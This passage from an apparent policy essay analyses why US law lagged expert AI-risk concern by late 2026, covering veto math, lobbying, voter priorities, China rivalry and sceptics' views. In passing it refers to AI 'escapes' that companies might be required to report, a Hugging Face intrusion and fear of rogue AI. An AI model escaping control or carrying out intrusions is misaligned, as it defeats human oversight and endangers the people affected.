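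These majorities are large but not large enough to pass a law over Trump's objections. Senators can block most bills by prolonging debate, and it takes 60 votes to stop them. If the president then vetoes the bill, two thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. The table assumes that every member votes, that every Democrat supports the bill, and that Democrats win none of the undecided House seats.

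| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 31 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate, because Josh Hawley and several other Republican senators already want action. He expects overriding a presidential veto to be very hard unless the rules are weakened until they do little. An override would require a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans to vote against a president of their own party.

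Trump seems to see the numbers the same way. After the election he said, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," but added that he was open to good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Democrats capture both chambers of Congress* (2026).

Congress can also act without a separate AI law. Wiblin suggests attaching measures to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill, and using hearings to question company staff under oath. Senators can hold up the president's nominees for jobs that involve AI. These powers could produce funding and information, but Wiblin doubts they would slow AI development enough. He guesses a veto-proof majority would require another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation.

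### Disagreement among experts

The simplest explanation for the gap is that officials hear conflicting advice, so a legislator who doesn't want to act can easily find an expert who supports inaction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares the race for superintelligence to Russian roulette. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

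But Abbass says governments should act to regulate AI. Although he and Russell disagree about extinction, both want governments to do more than the United States had done by December. Expert disagreement is therefore a much better explanation for why Congress hasn't banned superintelligence than for why there is no law on reporting incidents.

### Organised companies and a scattered public

Economists have long argued that a small group with a lot to lose will usually organise better than a large group whose members each have a little to gain. Suppose a safety law costs ten companies $1 billion each and gives every American a benefit worth $1,200, the previous section's figure for a 0.12% risk. The total benefit is about 40 times the cost, but each company still has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while few citizens will do much for $1,200 they won't receive in cash.

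AI companies have organised politically. Leading the Future, an industry-financed political fund, spent millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who had championed AI regulation in New York's legislature and was running for Congress, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Bores lost the race. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that replacing state AI laws with a national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

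Yet the industry's lobbying often fails. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the same trade group asked him to veto it. The heads of several leading AI companies also asked for government oversight in September. Trump cited this as a reason for suspicion, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. The companies may want rules that also bind their competitors, or that small rivals can't afford to follow. But lobbying by AI companies can't be the whole explanation when some of them are asking for more regulation than the president will accept.

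The White House has sometimes resisted regulation more firmly than state Republicans. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's bill on AI safety plans and incident reports. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary is weak evidence of what voters want, but supporting AI regulation didn't stop him from winning.

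### What voters care about most

People can want stricter AI rules and still vote on other issues. Midterm voters named the cost of living and government corruption among their main concerns in a survey reported in Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) attributes the result largely to anger at Trump and rising prices. A politician who ignores AI risk may lose few votes over it if voters are choosing mainly between positions on inflation.

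Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the figure combines two subjects, and people may oppose a data centre because it raises their electricity bills, without thinking much about rogue AI. In September, Johnson found time for a bill on data centres but not for one on frontier models, which fits this reading. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against Republicans.

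The election may still have changed the incentives. Democrats can now claim that voters want action on AI, whether or not most of them were thinking about extinction. So this explanation fits inaction before November better than it would fit inaction in 2027.

### Fear of losing to China

Johnson opposed a moratorium because, he said, "we will lose our edge to China". In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain this problem. In the dilemma, each side does best by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the United States and China each get 3 points if both hold back on AI and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.

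These payoffs assume that racing is safe. Suppose instead that each country that races creates a danger that costs both countries 2 points. A country that races alone now gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by holding back. If its rival is racing, it loses 2 points by joining the race and only 1 by staying out. Holding back is now the better choice in both cases. Aguirre makes the same argument when he says that neither Americans nor the Chinese benefit from AI that nobody can control. Fear of China therefore isn't a separate reason to reject a high risk estimate. It persuades mainly people who already think the risk is low, or who think the winner could make AI safe.

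Basu wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, but he sees no reason to race at full speed without one. He notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them. One case can't show that a dangerous technology is safer when two countries have it than when only one does, and nuclear weapons don't act on their own.

Rivalry with China explains opposition to a pause much better than opposition to milder rules. A law requiring companies to report escapes would hardly slow the companies down. Some safety measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, would even help the United States compete. Wiblin expects wide support in both parties for tighter controls on chip exports, and members of Congress were trying in November to add such controls to the defence bill. Congress seems more willing to restrict AI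 when the restrictions fall on China.

### Slow institutions

Congress had struggled to legislate on technology long before Coxon's warning. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little followed, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A children's online safety bill, also bipartisan, has stalled repeatedly. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress hadn't even passed a budget and asked why anyone expected it to deal with AI.

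Committees also resist losing jurisdiction. Some Democrats want a single House committee for AI, and Solender's sources said in September that the idea had wide support. After the election, some of the party's incoming committee leaders lobbied against it because it would take work away from their own committees.

But the same institutions acted quickly when the financial system nearly collapsed in 2008 and when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. In both years a Republican president worked with Democrats in Congress. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator. Both crises were already hurting voters when Congress acted, whereas the worst harm from AI is still a forecast. Slow procedures explain some of the delay, but officials can shorten them when they agree that an emergency exists. Trump doesn't agree that AI is an emergency, and improving the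 procedures wouldn't change his view.

### Unfamiliar risks

Officials may also find the danger too strange to take seriously. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Anyone who sincerely believes in an extreme risk therefore becomes less persuasive by describing it accurately. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* observed in 2025 that policymakers were inclined to dismiss such concerns as overblown and speculative.

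This bias is hard to distinguish from an honest judgment that the risk is small. An official who overlooks rare disasters and one who has studied the arguments and put the risk at 0.1% may vote the same way. Not all officials react like this, as the calls for action in September showed. The anonymous Democrat even supported an AI committee, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to learn much about the subject. That division of labour is sensible if the committee is created, but otherwise it leaves Congress with little expertise.

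### The case for holding back

The gap might also reflect good judgment. The estimates are unreliable, restrictions could delay useful products, and money spent on resilience might protect people from a wider range of dangers. Brookings' 2025 article argued that the declining attention to existential risk was appropriate for the time being, because other harms from AI were more urgent, but that policymakers still needed to understand the threat.

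The Korea Times' October editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that the recent incidents resulted mostly from poor oversight and engineering mistakes, which companies can fix with known security practices. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two people who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of catastrophe, similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than alarmed people suppose. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* adds that AI companies gain from describing their products as all-powerful before they sell shares. It also suggests that calls to slow down are convenient for companies struggling to finance and build data centres.

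These are reasonable objections to a ban or a long pause, but they don't justify US law as of December 2026. The Korea Times editorial calls on Congress to clarify who pays when AI harms outsiders and to require companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the government in confidence. GZERO Media expects a serious wave of AI-assisted hacking and considers the poor prospects for regulation a problem. If ordinary security mistakes did cause the 2026 intrusions, the case for a rule is stronger, because the companies knew how to prevent the intrusions and hadn't done so. Even on the sceptics' view, then, there is a gap between expert opinion and US law, though it is much smaller than the one Coxon sees.

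Another objection is that fear produces bad laws. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may reach for emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then regret it when the fear fades. This is a good argument against writing AI law in a panic, but waiting may make a panic more likely. Wiblin expects that after a severe AI disaster the public could be so angry that politicians would see interfering with AI companies as an advantage rather than a drawback. Many of the legislators would also know little about AI. Someone who worries mainly about excessive regulation might therefore prefer that Congress pass a moderate law before a disaster.
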